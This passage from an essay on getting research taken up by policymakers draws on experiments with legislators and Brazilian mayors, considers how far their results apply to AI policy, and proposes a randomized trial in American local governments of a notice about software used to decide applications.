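These experiments can't be ranked by effect size, because a 60% rise in cosponsors and a 34% rise in engagement with emails are changes in different outcomes. Zelizer, Hjort and Crowley all arranged for officials to talk to someone, and all report effects on more than attention, but none compared a meeting with an email about the same research. Scott and colleagues' emails also had some effect, so the meeting may matter less than having somebody who answers questions.

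Timing may also have helped. Zelizer briefed legislators on pending bills, Crowley and colleagues started from work that offices were already doing, and the Brazilian mayors were about to take office. Kingdon's model predicts that such timing matters, but these experiments don't test that, because none gave other officials the same research at a worse time.

Fit with existing routines has the largest effect in the American cities, and the evidence for it in Brazil is tentative. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed Hjort and colleagues' data and estimated that the session was more persuasive to municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, but they warn that another model could also explain the pattern.

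The Brazilian officials paid extra for larger studies, while the American cities largely ignored their own results. These findings are compatible, because an official can respond sensibly to evidence and still work in an organisation that does nothing with it. The Brazilians only had to revise an estimate, which they could do in a minute on a tablet, whereas a city that believed its trial still had to assign someone to send the letters.

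### How far the results carry over to AI

Research on reminder letters is easy for officials to adopt. Several trials had shown that the letters work, they cost little, and a mayor could introduce them without winning a vote. The Behavioural Insights Team's partners had also dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. A senator who wants to license AI developers has no trial to cite, needs a majority, and will face company lobbyists. If cities dropped most of their own messages, officials could well adopt an even smaller share of major AI proposals.

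Much AI research also describes a problem without testing a solution. An audit may show that a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but not whether a human reviewer, a different tool or a ban would help most. The mayors in Hjort's experiment, by contrast, learned what a specific policy had achieved elsewhere. A closer equivalent in AI would be a trial comparing how many qualified women get interviews at employers that add a human reviewer and at those that don't.

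Disagreement among experts is another difficulty. The policymakers in Lee's study saw established findings, but a legislator who asks qualified people about loss of control will hear several incompatible answers and can believe whichever expert agrees with her. Zelizer's briefings divided legislators even without rival briefings. AI ethics researchers may have an advantage because they have firmer evidence of harm, though experts often disagree about the remedy.

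Some of the results should still carry over. Zelizer's critical briefing was about a mistake in a bill, and experts can often agree on such mistakes even when they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. For example, two experts could both tell a senator that her definition of an advanced model would miss the systems she was worried about, even if one of them thought those systems were harmless.

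Organisational inertia probably affects AI policy too, since agencies that deal with AI also have limited staff and established procedures. A state that already makes contractors report data breaches could add a question about AI agents that enter systems without permission much more easily than it could set up a new inspectorate. But if researchers proposed only such additions, they might never get the inspectorate, even if the danger required one.

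There is little direct evidence on AI. Only one of the adoption studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list concerns it. That study examined whether 301 Pakistani deputy ministers supported using AI in policy after training on the subject, not whether they would act on research about AI's harms.

### A trial for neglected research

These results suggest spending some money on getting a neglected line of research to officials before assuming that they have rejected it. Scott and colleagues cite a survey in which over half of state legislators placed a high value on research evidence but fewer than a quarter said they had access to good research. Sending another paper would probably help less than finding an official who is about to revise a relevant form or contract and offering to work on it with her.

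Critical AI research can use this approach, though less easily than technical work. A scholar who thinks a welfare office should stop automating decisions can't express that view by rewording a letter, but she could find out when the software contract is up for renewal and offer to brief the staff who will decide whether to renew it. This approach doesn't help with studies that have no funding.

A trial in American cities and counties could test the idea. Many local governments buy software that scores applicants for jobs, housing or benefits, and researchers who study it ask whether people can challenge its decisions. One modest remedy is to tell rejected applicants that software played a part and explain how to ask for a person to review the case. The first stage would test this notice in a few cities, because nobody should promote it to hundreds without knowing whether it works. The researchers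 would count how many applicants asked for a review, how many decisions the reviewers changed, and how many of those changes were correct. If the notice achieved nothing, the trial would end after this stage.

If it worked, they would offer it to about 1,400 other local governments that use such software, and leave a further 700 alone for comparison. They would vary three things independently, giving eight versions of the offer:

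- Half the governments would get wording to add to the rejection letter they already send, and half would get the same wording as a separate notice.
- Half would get an email, and half would get the same email plus a call with one of the researchers.
- Half would see the results of the first stage, and half would get only the recommendation.

The first comparison would randomise what DellaVigna and colleagues could only observe. The last would test whether research adds anything to a recommendation from a trusted source, a question Hjort and colleagues left open.

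Each of the three comparisons would include every government, with about 700 on each side. If 10% adopted the notice in one half and 15% in the other, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would be too small to show reliably whether, for example, a call helps more with a new notice than with an existing letter.

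After 18 months, people who did not know which version each government received would collect the actual letters, using public records requests where necessary. They should count every government that the researchers offered a call, including those that declined, because a funder would have to pay for those attempts too. They should also record how many hours the calls took.

This trial would show how to deliver research on one neglected subject, but not whether officials care less about that subject than about others. To test that, the researchers could offer a second set of governments a measure from AI safety research, such as requiring an employee's approval before an AI agent acts outside the city's own systems. As in the first set, some governments would receive the measure as an addition to an existing form and others as a new procedure. City officials outside the trial could help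 choose a measure from each subject so that the two seemed equally cheap and easy.

If governments then adopted the safety measure far more often, delivery alone could not explain the gap. They might care more about security, or just find the safety measure more useful. Interviewing some governments that adopted only one measure could help separate these explanations, as could repeating the trial with different measures from each field.
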